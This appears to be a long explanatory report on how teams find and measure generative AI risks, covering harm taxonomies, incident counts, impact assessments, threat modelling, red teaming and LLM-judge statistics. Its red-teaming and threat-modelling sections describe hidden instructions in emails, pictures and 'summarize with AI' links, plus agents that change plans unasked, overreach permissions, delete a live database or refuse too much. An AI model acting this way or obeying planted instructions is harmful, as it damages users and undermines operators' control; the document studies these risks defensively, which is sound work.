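| Shelby and colleagues: Interpersonal harm | Whether the chatbot draws teenagers away from family and friends | User researchers and child development experts |
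| Microsoft's bug bar: Self-Harm | Whether the reported reply is in scope for investigation | Security response staff |

MIT's repository would classify the event by cause as an unintentional result of an AI's action after deployment. From this, the team can at least see that catching malicious users would not have prevented it.

The chatbot's reply would probably pass both AILuminate tests because it does not encourage self-harm and it includes a disclaimer. For specialized advice, Ghosh and colleagues tell evaluators to check only whether a reply gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer, and to ignore whether the advice is accurate. This makes judging simpler and more consistent, but it is a poor test of whether advice is safe to follow.

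The label can also change what expertise a team looks for. For suicide and self-harm, MLCommons hired a group of clinical psychiatry specialists from Stanford, because ordinary reviewers might not notice what is wrong with a reply. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the specialists developed a method for rating how suicidal the user seems and then judging the reply based on that rating. A psychiatrist using this method might well object to the advice about the girl's parents, which a reviewer looking for a disclaimer would have no reason to question.

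A team should at least record every label that fits and run the tests for each. If it has to choose one label, it should choose based on what went wrong. A better self-harm filter would do little for this girl, because the problem is two months of growing reliance and a reply that contains no forbidden content.

### How the lists compare with real incidents

Teams can use reports of actual harm to check whether these lists cover the right things. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 publicly reported incidents in which generative AI was at fault. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, two public collections whose entries people submit and review by hand.

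Two researchers labelled each incident with the kind of output involved, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. They practised together on a random 10% of the cases, labelled the rest separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst case. For example, one chatbot convinced its user to euthanise her dog, and they assumed this was the wrong decision. The counts may therefore include harms that never happened.

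The study found 41 kinds of harm and 14 kinds of failure. These were the most common failures:

| Failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud or fake sexual images | 198 |
| Problematic collection or use of data | 86 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as cheating by students | 80 |
| Hallucination | 56 |
| Output that breaks the norms of its setting, such as gibberish | 36 |
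| Poor-quality training data | 25 |
| Improper use, such as a professional failing to check the output | 23 |
| Weakness against hostile prompts | 19 |
| Failure of a safety feature | 13 |

One incident can appear in several rows. For example, when lawyers submitted invented cases to a court, the researchers recorded both hallucination and improper use, because the harm required both a false answer and a person who didn't check it.

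Most incidents hurt people who were not using the AI system. The largest category was harm to autonomy, mostly through impersonation. All but one of the cases in this category harmed people or organisations other than the user. In some, criminals used a faked voice or video of a company's executive to defraud the company. Among users, the most common cause of harm was the AI system's hallucinations.

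Testing a chatbot's answers mainly protects the people who read them. To protect everyone else, a product team also has to ask who could be hurt without using the product, and how a customer could deliberately misuse it. Malicious use appears in 198 incidents, while weakness against hostile prompts appears in only 19. This suggests that many abusers didn't need to trick the system, although public reports often leave out such details.

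The lists cover these cases unevenly. NIST has a category for sexual images made without consent and mentions impersonation under information integrity, but it has no separate heading for fraud. MIT's repository has a subdomain for fraud and scams. AILuminate includes fraud under nonviolent crimes, but it tests only text replies, and 280 of the 499 incidents involved images, audio, video or a mixture of formats. In mid-2026 MLCommons still listed 12 hazard categories. It had added jailbreak tests with prompts that combine text and pictures, but these also assess only the text reply.

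Li and colleagues also found a harm they had not seen in earlier taxonomies, which they call "overburdening ecosystems". Several magazines closed their online submission pages because AI-written stories had overwhelmed their editors. The team behind a writing assistant could easily miss this harm because each story may be harmless by itself.

The counts show what has happened, but a team can't use them as probabilities because nobody knows how many times people used these systems without a reported incident. Journalists and the public are also more likely to report a sensational deepfake than a less noticeable failure. Companies have little reason to disclose problems they find during development, and workers who use AI against the rules tend to hide it.

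Slow harms are the largest gap in the data. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so they are unlikely to include isolation, addiction or the gradual loss of a skill. Li and colleagues point out that these harms may fall largely on users, so counting them could change the finding about who suffers most. The girl in the example above might never appear in a database unless her case ended in a sudden tragedy.

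### Dependence, children and agents

NIST's 2024 Profile discusses emotional entanglement in only one sentence. By November 2026, researchers had classified such harms in much more detail. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) sorts the relational harms of AI companions into 35 categories, grouped by whether they affect the individual, the relationship with the AI, or the person's wider social life. It separately lists signs of emotional overreliance that a reviewer can see in a conversation, such as a user relying on the AI to regulate emotions. No single behaviour on the list establishes clinical dependence.

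Companies and standards bodies are responding more slowly. Microsoft has added tests on AI companionship to its internal testing platform and belongs to an MLCommons task force on psychosocial risks. The task force aims to produce shared tests for areas such as crisis prevention and unqualified advice, but its members were still discussing how to define the risks when Microsoft described it in 2026.

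Lists of harms written with adults in mind also fit children badly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children, starting from general taxonomies that included the one by Shelby and colleagues. The broad categories held up fairly well, but the researchers had to refine the narrower types, mainly for sexualisation, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and dependency. A team whose product attracts teenagers could therefore use a respected general list and still describe the most serious risks to them too vaguely to test.

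Agents can also cause damage without writing anything objectionable. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and their agents, cites a case in which a coding agent reportedly deleted the live database of the company PocketOS. AILuminate's content categories don't cover this. If no attacker was involved, it doesn't fit NIST's description of information security well either. NIST's closest category may be Human-AI Configuration, on the grounds that people trusted the agent with too much access. In MIT's repository, it could count as a lack of capability or robustness.

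Microsoft now has a separate method for finding risks in agents, which covers misuse of tools, agents gaining permissions they shouldn't have, false information planted in an agent's memory, and agents interfering with one another. For the office email agent, this means testing which messages it sends and which files it changes or deletes, even when its writing is polite and accurate.

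## How does a team find the risks of one application?

A team with a good list of possible harms still has to work out which ones its own product could cause. Microsoft reported in 2025 that its teams do this using impact assessments, threat modelling, red teaming, customer feedback, past incidents and outside research. A new product has no customers or incidents yet, so its team depends mostly on the first three.

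Suppose a company with 20,000 employees wants an assistant that answers questions about workplace benefits, such as health insurance, parental leave and pensions. The assistant searches the benefits handbook, can see the enrolment record of the employee who is asking, and replies in English or Spanish.

### Intake

The work starts with a short questionnaire. At Microsoft, employees answer "a small set of fact-based questions", and software then directs the project to the requirements that apply to it. Factual questions work better here than asking for opinions, because an engineer can check whether a product sends messages or stores personal data but may guess too optimistically when asked "is this high-risk?"

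Microsoft's 2026 report doesn't list the questions. For the benefits assistant, useful ones would include whether it handles health information, whether it remembers earlier conversations, whether it can change anything without approval, and which countries it will operate in.

Intake can also catch products that a company must not build. Before the EU's bans on uses such as social scoring took effect, Microsoft sent its engineering teams screening questions about systems already on the market. Experts read the answers and followed up on unclear ones. Microsoft then kept the questions in its workflow tool for new projects.

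The routing depends on accurate answers, and these go out of date. If the benefits team says "no memory" in March and adds memory in September, someone has to update the answer so that the project gets the new requirements it needs. Microsoft introduced quality checks on this process in the past year but doesn't say how often they catch a mistake.

### The three Sensitive Use triggers

Some products need closer review by specialists. Microsoft calls these Sensitive Uses, and a product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any one of three triggers. The middle column gives Microsoft's examples.

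| Trigger | Microsoft's example | How the benefits assistant could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities | A system that prioritises access to health care | A wrong answer makes an employee miss the deadline for health insurance |
| Significant physical or psychological injury | A safety alert system in a factory | An employee in a mental health crisis gets a summary of therapy cover and no urgent help |
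| A restriction of human rights | Computer vision in public spaces that could limit the right to assemble | Managers read the questions to find out who is planning a pregnancy |

The benefits team would therefore report its product to the Office of Responsible AI, the central group that runs these reviews. The reviewers give the team mitigation requirements specific to that project. In 2024 Microsoft said that the highest-impact cases also go to a panel with expertise in human rights, social science, privacy and security.

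Applying the triggers takes a lot of judgement, because almost any chatbot could injure someone psychologically in some circumstances. Microsoft seems to interpret them broadly. It reviewed Copilot Cowork as a Sensitive Use because of its agentic capabilities, which are not among the triggers.

Other organisations that borrow the triggers may read them more narrowly. Whitman, Atkinson and Garland, in *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, answered "no" to all three for a chatbot that a New Zealand government agency piloted in 2024 to answer questions about public services. One of its suggested prompts was "what benefits am I entitled to as a business owner?" The first trigger covers access to social welfare benefits and services, so another team could easily have answered "yes". Whitman and colleagues argued elsewhere in the form that the chatbot's answers were referrals,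 not advice, but a person who gets a wrong answer may still give up on a benefit.

### The impact assessment

Researchers had introduced 38 methods of AI impact assessment by 2021, according to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024). One of the most detailed public forms is Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022). Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard that the form belongs to, so its teams may now use a different version.

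A team that finds a serious risk early can still choose a different design with little rework. The 2022 edition of the Standard required teams to complete the assessment early, typically while defining the product vision, and to get approval before development started. Microsoft also required them to update it every year, for each new intended use, and before each new release stage.

**Intended uses.** The team first describes who will use the system, for what, and where. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) suggests listing every possible use, however outlandish, and then sorting the list into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuses. The team designs and tests the system for intended uses but not for unsupported ones, which are still foreseeable. Misuse can be deliberate or accidental.

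An employee checking her parental leave is an intended use of the benefits assistant. A manager asking it which of his staff deserve promotion is an unsupported use, and an employee trying to extract a colleague's records is a misuse.

Sorting uses this way may lead a team to pay less attention to those it labels "unsupported". The guide's example is a system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. An insurer could use the same predictions to refuse to pay for longer stays. The team lists this use as unsupported, but the label doesn't reduce the harm to the patient.

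Under **fitness for purpose**, the form asks for evidence that the system will solve the problem. Microsoft reported in 2024 that the team behind GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, treated a failure to make developers more productive as a risk in its own right. The benefits team should ask whether a better search page would solve its problem without the risk of invented policies.

The form has space for ten groups of affected people, and the team fills it in separately for each intended use. Direct stakeholders interact with the system or are the subject of its outputs. Indirect stakeholders, such as bystanders and relatives, are affected by the system without using it. Microsoft took this structure from Value Sensitive Design, an approach that Batya Friedman and David Hendry set out in a 2019 book.

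The guide recommends splitting a group when its members face different risks. In the hospital example, the team separates emergency patients from scheduled ones because the prediction is more likely to be wrong for an emergency patient, whose medical history the hospital may not have. The benefits team might separate new employees, who have a short time to choose insurance, from those who enrolled years ago.

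For each group, the team lists possible benefits and harms, using prompts about topics such as oversight, fairness and reliability. In the hospital example, the team could easily miss a harm to patients on low incomes. Some may have gone home early in the past because they couldn't afford to stay. A system that learns from their records could predict short stays for similar patients, even very sick ones, and leave them without a bed.

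Next, the team records where the system will perform badly, how each predictable error would affect people, and how someone could abuse the system. The guide suggests thinking like a hacker, considering what a non-expert would assume about the system, and imagining "a very negative news story" about it.

Finally, the team lists all the harms in one table. Beside each harm, it writes the applicable goal from Microsoft's Standard, if any, and its first ideas for mitigation.

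The summary table has no column for likelihood or severity, so a team can complete every field and still not have the ranked list of risks that NIST's Map function calls for. A team can also leave out harms that it identified elsewhere on the form. Whitman and colleagues listed only one harm in their summary, biased information, although they wrote elsewhere that GovGPT might give incorrect or conflicting answers, and that people might trick it into producing falsehoods and share them online to defame someone. They planned a pop-up notice about the chatbot's limitations, but a reviewer who read only the summary would not have seen the problem it addressed. The government withheld the table of harms to each group when it released the form, so the team may have identified other harms.

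### Threat modelling

Unlike an impact assessment, which starts from people, threat modelling starts from the parts of the system. The team diagrams how information moves through the product, marks each point where someone could add or extract information, and asks what an attacker could gain there. Microsoft requires threat modelling for all its products as part of its security process.

The benefits assistant takes information from the employee's question, the handbook and the enrolment record. The handbook contains no secrets, but if 40 people in human resources can edit it, anyone with access to one of their accounts could plant a false instruction that reaches every employee who asks.

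Agents make this harder because they choose their own steps, so the team can't draw every route in advance. It also has to consider what a series of permitted actions could do in combination. To illustrate the four agent risks in Microsoft's 2026 method, suppose a second version of the benefits assistant can enrol employees in plans and remember their preferences.

- Tool misuse: an employee asks what would happen if she dropped her dental cover, and the agent drops it. It had permission to change plans, but she had only asked a question.
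- Excess permissions: the agent works through a payroll service that can see everyone's salary, and so gains access that the employee doesn't have.
- Corrupted memory: someone plants a false "preference" in the agent's memory, and the agent relies on it for months.
- Interference between agents: the benefits agent guesses that an employee has left the company, and a payroll agent treats the guess as a fact and stops her pay.

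Corrupted memory is already a practical problem. Microsoft researchers found that the links behind some "summarize with AI" buttons on websites contain hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant, for example to favour a certain product in future recommendations.

More than 3,000 engineers attended Microsoft's workshops on the new method, but Microsoft doesn't compare the risks that teams found with and without it. The main reason to expect the method to help is that the older approach had no specific place for problems such as false memories.

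### Red teaming as a way to discover risks

Impact assessments and threat models depend on what people can imagine in advance. In red teaming, testers probe the working system and often find risks that nobody anticipated. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public account of this work at Microsoft. By October 2024, the company's central AI Red Team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

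The team describes each problem with the same five elements:

| Element | Meaning | Example: an assistant that summarises email |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The email assistant |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The steps that person takes | Sending an email with a hidden instruction |
| Weakness | What makes the problem possible | The model struggles to tell instructions from content |
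| Impact | What happens as a result | The user clicks a malicious link and loses data |

Although impact comes last in the table, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting there and working backwards. A team that starts with a favourite attack may prove only that the attack works. If the benefits team starts with "an employee loses her health insurance", it will look for every route to that outcome, including ones that involve no attacker.

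The actor can be an ordinary user with no hostile intent. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when such a user gets harmful content by accident than when an attacker forces the system to produce it. In one operation, testers gave an image generator prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning gender, produced 50 images for each prompt, and labelled the people by hand to look for stereotypes. In others, they played users who were grieving or thinking about self-harm.

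When testers play attackers, simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers typed the request, but often complied when they placed the same instructions on a picture. Other weaknesses are in the software around the AI model, and tests of the model alone would miss them. For example, a video application contained an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach the company's internal systems. Its developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

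Benchmarks such as AILuminate cover only harms that have already been defined, whereas a red team can explore new ones. Microsoft's red team did this when it connected a language model to speech software to test whether the combination could run a voice scam without human help.

The team's tool, PyRIT, helps it test at scale by generating attacks, sending them in bulk and scoring the replies. Automatic scoring works well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found it less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where they turned to experts. People are also needed to test models in different languages. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models, which had received safety training only in English, the safeguards carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but they don't assume the same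 for languages with less training data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues work for Microsoft and describe their own operations, so their paper is good evidence that red teaming finds real problems, but it doesn't show how many problems red teaming misses. After finding a harmful reply, a team still needs systematic measurement to learn how often users will see replies like it. An operation that finds nothing may just have been too short, and the paper's last lesson is that the work of securing an AI system never ends.

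The central team only finds risks, and product teams have to fix them. It concentrates on the highest-risk systems and gives product teams tools and guidance to test their own products. The engineers who built the benefits assistant might therefore run most of the attacks on it, and they would still hold many of the assumptions they made while building it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that developers must assume a model can produce any output if it receives untrusted input, and can reveal any private information in its input. This advice could change the assistant's design before anyone tests it, because the safest way to stop the assistant from disclosing a colleague's medical claims is never to give it access to them.

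### The benefits assistant's risk list

The assistant can make things up even when it has no access to private records. In 2024 Microsoft described chatbots that gave realistic but false answers to questions outside their source material, sometimes attributing actions to people who hadn't done them. Its example was a workplace benefits chatbot asked about an employee's performance. If a manager asks whether Dana Ruiz has been reliable this year, the assistant might reply that she has "missed several deadlines", even though it has no access to her file.

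The list below and its scores are invented. Likelihood runs from 1 (less than once in ten years) to 5 (every week), and severity from 1 (a brief annoyance) to 5 (death or permanent injury).

| Harm | Who bears it | Likelihood | Severity | Proposed test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives the wrong enrolment deadline, and someone goes without health insurance | The employee and their family | 3 | 4 | Ask 200 questions and check the answers against the handbook | Benefits manager |
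| Answers in Spanish are vaguer, so people waste time looking elsewhere | Spanish-speaking employees | 5 | 2 | Ask the same questions in both languages and compare | Language lead |
| The assistant invents a statement about a named employee's performance | The named employee, who may never see it | 2 | 4 | Ask about fictional employees, both directly and in the middle of benefits questions | Lead engineer |
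| The assistant reveals a colleague's insurance record | The colleague | 2 | 4 | Try to obtain planted test records from another account | Security engineer |
| The assistant misses signs of a suicidal crisis in a question about therapy cover | The employee and their family | 1 | 5 | Run conversations written with clinicians | Product manager |

The likelihoods are guesses until the team measures how often each failure occurs. The owner column names one person for each risk, who has to arrange the test and act on the result. The findings from Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a separate form, are also supposed to lead to action by becoming items on the engineers' work list.

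To prevent errors like the invented statement about performance, Microsoft suggests instructing the chatbot to answer only certain questions, keeping its replies to the right source material, and isolating private data. Copilot Cowork refuses requests to evaluate individual employees. A person can also check the answers. Microsoft's human resources department uses Copilot to draft replies to employees, which its advisers review and finalise. The hypothetical assistant replies directly, so nobody would catch the remark about Dana Ruiz before the manager read it.

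Many teams rank their risks by multiplying likelihood by severity. Here, the wrong deadline scores 12, the Spanish answers score 10, and the two risks involving colleagues score 8 each. The missed crisis, which could kill someone, scores only 5 and comes last, so a team with time to fix only four problems would leave it out.

The scores are labels for rough categories, but multiplying them treats a death (5) as only two and a half times as bad as wasted time (2). Suppose the vague Spanish answers waste an hour a year for each of 500 people, or 500 hours in total. Suppose also that the missed crisis leads to one death every 20 years, and that the person would have lived another 40 years, or about 350,000 hours. That averages about 17,500 hours lost a year. By this crude measure, the missed crisis is 35 times worse than the Spanish answers, yet it has half the score.

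Multiplying real quantities would avoid this mistake, but teams rarely have good numbers for rare events. A simpler rule is to keep the two scores separate and examine every risk with a severity of 5, however unlikely it seems. This fits NIST's advice to give the most urgent attention to risks of serious injury or death.

### Who is consulted, and who is absent

Most of the people who fill in these lists work on the product. Microsoft's guide tells teams to hold at least one session for each activity and to invite team members with different kinds of expertise. It mentions conversations with outside experts, focus groups and surveys, but only as possible evidence that the system suits its purpose. Reviewers who sign the form confirm that team members with different expertise worked on it, but they don't have to confirm that anyone outside the team did.

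Sensitive products can get much more outside input. For Copilot Health, Microsoft not only had clinicians test the product but also consulted its disability and accessibility specialists early on and interviewed or surveyed prospective users from different socio-economic backgrounds. It then limited the first release to US adults, to match the people it had studied. Microsoft has also worked with teenagers in several regions to write guidance on AI companions. For GovGPT, a Māori business network contributed examples of questions its members might ask.

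People who never use a product are much harder to include. In Microsoft's *Harms Modeling* exercise, designers consider children, older adults, ethnic minorities and other groups who may suffer unusual or disproportionate harm, as well as places such as sacred sites. But designers can consider a group without speaking to any of its members, and may guess wrong about what they fear.

In the benefits example, Dana Ruiz has no reason to join a user study, because she isn't the one asking the question. Relatives who depend on an employee's insurance don't work for the company, and contractors may not have access to the assistant. The team could reach some of these people through a union or staff representative. It could also ask the advisers who handle benefits complaints, since they know which mistakes cause people to lose money or medical care.

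## How are the risks measured, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

The benefits team could only guess how often its assistant would invent a remark about an employee such as Dana Ruiz. To measure this, the team has to test the assistant many times and compute a defect rate, the share of tested outputs that break a stated rule.

### From a worry to a defect rate

For the remark about Dana Ruiz, the work has seven steps:

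1. The team defines the harm: an unsupported statement about a named person's work, which could cost that person a promotion.
2. It writes a rule for recognising the harm. A reply is a defect if it makes a claim about a named employee's performance, attendance or character that the assistant has no source for.
3. It builds test prompts. A template might be "Ask about [benefit], then ask whether [employee] has been reliable this year", with software filling the brackets.
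4. It runs the whole application on every prompt, including the filters and the handbook, and saves the replies.
5. A judge, who can be a person or an AI model, labels each reply as a defect or not.
6. The team divides the number of defects by the number of replies.
7. It compares the result with a threshold that it chose before the test.

*A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early published design by Microsoft staff for automating these steps. One AI model plays the user and another judges the replies, though OpenAI's GPT-4 did both jobs in the experiments. Human experts wrote the templates and the judge's instructions, which included definitions and examples.

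In one template from Magooda and colleagues, a user called John tells a chatbot that he has read about a topic, such as the Champions League schedule, and asks for more information. A language model writes John's messages. This makes it easy to produce thousands of different conversations, but they warn that the model may not write as real users do and may miss the way some groups speak. For example, the test might never include an employee who mixes Spanish and English in one sentence.

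A team can also define a defect by a cut-off on a scale. Experts might rate violent content from 1 to 10 and count anything rated 7 or higher as a defect. If they moved the cut-off to 6, the defect rate could rise without any change in the product, so a rate means little unless the team publishes the definition with it.

Magooda and colleagues checked their GPT-4 judge by having it and human raters score 266 answers from 1 to 5 for groundedness, meaning how well the source material supports an answer. The two gave the same score 60% of the time and came within one point of each other 80.5% of the time. The researchers had not yet measured how often two people agreed, so it's hard to say how bad 60% was. They also found that the judge cited nonexistent parts of a conversation to justify a score, and gave different scores to the same text on different runs. They therefore ran the judge several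 times, for instance five or seven, and took the most common answer, which reduces random variation but can't fix a mistake the judge makes every time.

### From a concept to a number

The first two steps look easy, but a mistake there makes everything after them misleading. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from political science that separates four levels:

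| Level | Meaning | Benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by an idea | "Unfair remarks about employees" |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition, tied to things an observer can detect | Claims about a named employee's performance, attendance or character that have no source |
| Measurement instruments | The guidelines, judges and scoring rules that apply the definition | The judge's instructions and the rule for counting defects |
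| Measurements | The resulting numbers | 30 defects in 1,000 replies |

The main example is text that demeans social groups. A team first chooses the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then looks in fields like social psychology and linguistics for patterns that a reader can spot, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Finally, it decides how to combine the counts of these patterns, in this case by adding them up.

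Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often jump from a broad concept straight to the instruments for measuring it. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, offer only broad definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts.

The benefits team could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a manager writes, "Dana missed three deadlines, so can I refuse her leave?" and the assistant repeats the claim about deadlines. One judge might call this a defect because the assistant has no source, while another might say that the manager supplied the claim. The team has to settle this in the definition before it can interpret the count. A written definition also lets people who don't build software take part. A staff representative can object to a sentence in plain English much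 more easily than to the settings of an AI judge.

A clear definition can still be a bad one, and there is no answer sheet for an abstract idea such as unfairness. Wallach and colleagues therefore recommend seven kinds of evidence about validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is said to measure:

| Kind of validity | What it asks | A check for the benefits team |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look reasonable? | Show the definition and prompts to a colleague |
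| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the idea, and only those? | Ask staff whether faint praise can also damage someone |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other good measures of the same thing? | Compare the AI judge with trained human readers |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Check that the judge isn't just flagging a negative tone |
| Predictive | Does it predict related events outside the test? | See whether flagged replies lead to more complaints |
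| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what is already known? | Check that asking for an opinion of someone produces more defects than asking about dental cover |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | See whether a stricter filter blocks honest questions about an employee's leave |

These checks have no fixed pass mark. Wallach and colleagues say that deciding what is "sufficiently valid" is one of the trickiest parts of the work, and they ask for stronger evidence when more depends on the result. A team has to repeat the checks whenever it uses a test in a new setting.

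### ASSERT, the current design

On 2 June 2026, Microsoft released ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing), an open-source tool whose design builds on the work of Wallach and colleagues. According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, the tool turns a plain-language description of how a product should behave into a test a team can run.

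A developer starts with a description such as "the assistant must not assess employees". ASSERT uses an AI model to turn it into a more exact definition with edge cases, and then into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours. Developers and policy experts can edit the list before anything else happens. This is the biggest improvement on the 2023 design, because people can now read and correct the definition.

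ASSERT then generates the test cases. The developer lists the conditions to vary, such as the type of request, the kind of user or the tools available, and the software spreads the cases across them. Some cases are innocent requests, and others are attacks. For the benefits assistant, the team could ask for equal numbers of English and Spanish conversations, with both managers and ordinary employees in each language.

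When ASSERT runs a case, it records the final reply and the searches, tool calls and decisions that led to it, so the AI judge can catch an agent that opened a file it had no permission to read. For each case, the judge gives a label, a reason, the rule it applied and the turn or action that determined the label.

Microsoft compared ASSERT with a similar in-house method on five behaviours, including flattery and unsafe health advice, using three models. ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended range of behaviour and found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. It also produced about half as many cases in which every model behaved the same way, and such cases can't be used to tell a better system from a worse one. Microsoft was testing its own tool. It also measured coverage against the behaviour that someone intended to test, so the results can't reveal a harm that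 nobody thought of.

Across more than ten risks and other concepts, the AI judges typically agreed with human reviewers 80–90% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with one another about 90% of the time. The AI judges' agreement with people was much higher than the 60% from 2023, but the tasks were different, so the comparison is only rough.

Microsoft's demonstration shows why a team should look at each type of failure separately. In five test conversations, a travel-planning agent broke a policy in three (60%) and refused too much in two (40%). A single average would have hidden that the agent was both too lax and too strict. But with only five conversations, the 60% result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

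### What 30 flags in 1,000 mean

Suppose the benefits team runs 1,000 conversations in which someone mentions a named employee, and the AI judge flags 30 of the replies, a measured defect rate of 3%. Another 1,000 conversations would probably give a slightly different count, so the team should report a range. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for low rates, runs from about 2.1% to 4.3%. If the team repeated the test many times, about 95% of these ranges would contain the rate at which the judge flags replies.

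This range doesn't allow for mistakes by the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how to correct for them using a method that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. The team needs to know the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real defects it catches, and its specificity, which is the share of good replies it correctly clears. The team estimates both by comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a separate set of replies, known as a calibration set.

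Say the judge catches 90% of real defects and clears 98% of good replies. If the true defect rate is *r*, the judge should flag 0.90 × *r* of the replies correctly and 0.02 × (1 − *r*) by mistake. The team sets the total equal to 0.03 and solves for *r*:

*r* = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88 ≈ 1.1%

The true rate is probably little more than a third of the measured one. In whole numbers, the 1,000 replies look like this:

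| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real defects | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Good replies | 20 | 969 | 989 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Two thirds of the flags are false alarms, even though the judge is right about 98% of the time, because there are so many good replies that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces more flags than all the real defects. Magooda and colleagues advise treating the measured amount of harmful content as a lower bound on the real amount. I think this is wrong as a general rule, because with this judge the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below about 17% and too low above that.

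With the same correction applied to both ends of the interval, the range of 2.1% to 4.3% becomes roughly 0.1% to 2.6%. If the team had set a threshold of 2%, the assistant would fail on the uncorrected result of 3% and pass on the corrected estimate of 1.1%. But the upper end of the corrected range is still above 2%, so the team can't be confident that the assistant meets the threshold. If the team ran 4,000 conversations and the judge again flagged 3%, the corrected range would narrow to about 0.6% to 1.8%, and the assistant would pass because the whole range is below 2%.

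All of this assumes that the team knows the judge's error rates exactly, and small errors in those rates can change the corrected defect rate a lot. If the judge really clears 97% of good replies instead of 98%, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would explain all 30 flags. If it clears 99%, the corrected rate is about 2.2%.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for an interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose the team estimated the 90% from 100 real defects and the 98% from 200 good replies. For the original 1,000 conversations, the formula gives a range from zero to about 3.5%. Most of the extra width comes from the good replies, because the calibration set has few of them relative to how much they affect the result. If people labelled 2,000 good replies instead of 200, the upper end would fall to about 2.7%. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot,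 perhaps ten replies of each type, and using the results to decide which type needs more labels.

The correction can also introduce error if the judge's error rates in the calibration set don't match those for the system under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines this problem, especially in comparisons that use one calibration set for several models. For example, the team might calibrate its judge on an old version of the assistant that gave short answers. If the new version gives longer answers and the judge clears only 97% of the good ones, the formula would give a defect rate of 1.1% for a version with no defects.

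An error in the judge's specificity changes the result more when the judge is weak. The formula's denominator is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.88 for the benefits team's judge, so an error of one percentage point in the specificity changes the result by about 1.1 points. If the judge caught only 65% of defects and cleared only 65% of good replies, the denominator would be 0.30, and the same error would change the result by more than three points.

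A judge can agree with people at a high rate and still miss rare defects. When only 1.1% of replies are defective, a judge that cleared every reply would agree with a perfect human reader 98.9% of the time and find no defects. Microsoft reports agreement of 80–90% for ASSERT's judges but doesn't give separate figures for missed defects and false alarms. A team that uses ASSERT should measure both on its own product.

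### What zero defects would mean

If the team fixes the assistant and then finds no defects in 1,000 new conversations, it still can't be sure that the problem is gone.

If the true defect rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no defects in 1,000 conversations would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. So by the usual 95% standard, a test that finds no defects in 1,000 conversations can't rule out rates up to about 0.3%. When a test finds no defects, dividing three by the number of conversations gives a good estimate of this limit.

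For a company of 20,000 people, a rate this low might mean very few incidents. But if the company sold the assistant to other employers and usage reached 100,000 conversations a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300 defects a day. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 conversations without a defect, even assuming that the judge misses nothing.

It also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Wallach and colleagues point out that a result generalises only to the population that the test cases represent, such as typical use or deliberate attacks. The benefits team's prompts all named an employee. If only one in 50 real conversations does so, that is 2,000 out of 100,000 a day, and a defect rate of 0.3% would mean about six defects a day instead of 300.

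The mismatch could just as easily hide defects. Suppose the assistant goes wrong in 1% of ordinary conversations and 10% of conversations where a manager is angry with an employee. If the angry conversations make up a tenth of the test, the measured defect rate is 1.9%. During annual performance reviews, when they might make up 60% of real conversations about employees, the actual rate would be 6.4%.

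The team can't fully solve this problem before release because it has no record of how people use the product. It can't simply replay conversations from another chatbot, because what people type depends on the answers they have just received. Simulated users can react to the assistant's replies, but Wallach and colleagues say the team would have to validate them carefully. Magooda and colleagues say a defect rate of 0% means only that the product "did not appear to fail any tests" in the current set. They consider their numbers useful for comparing systems, but not for estimating how often harm will occur in the world.

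### When attack rates can be compared

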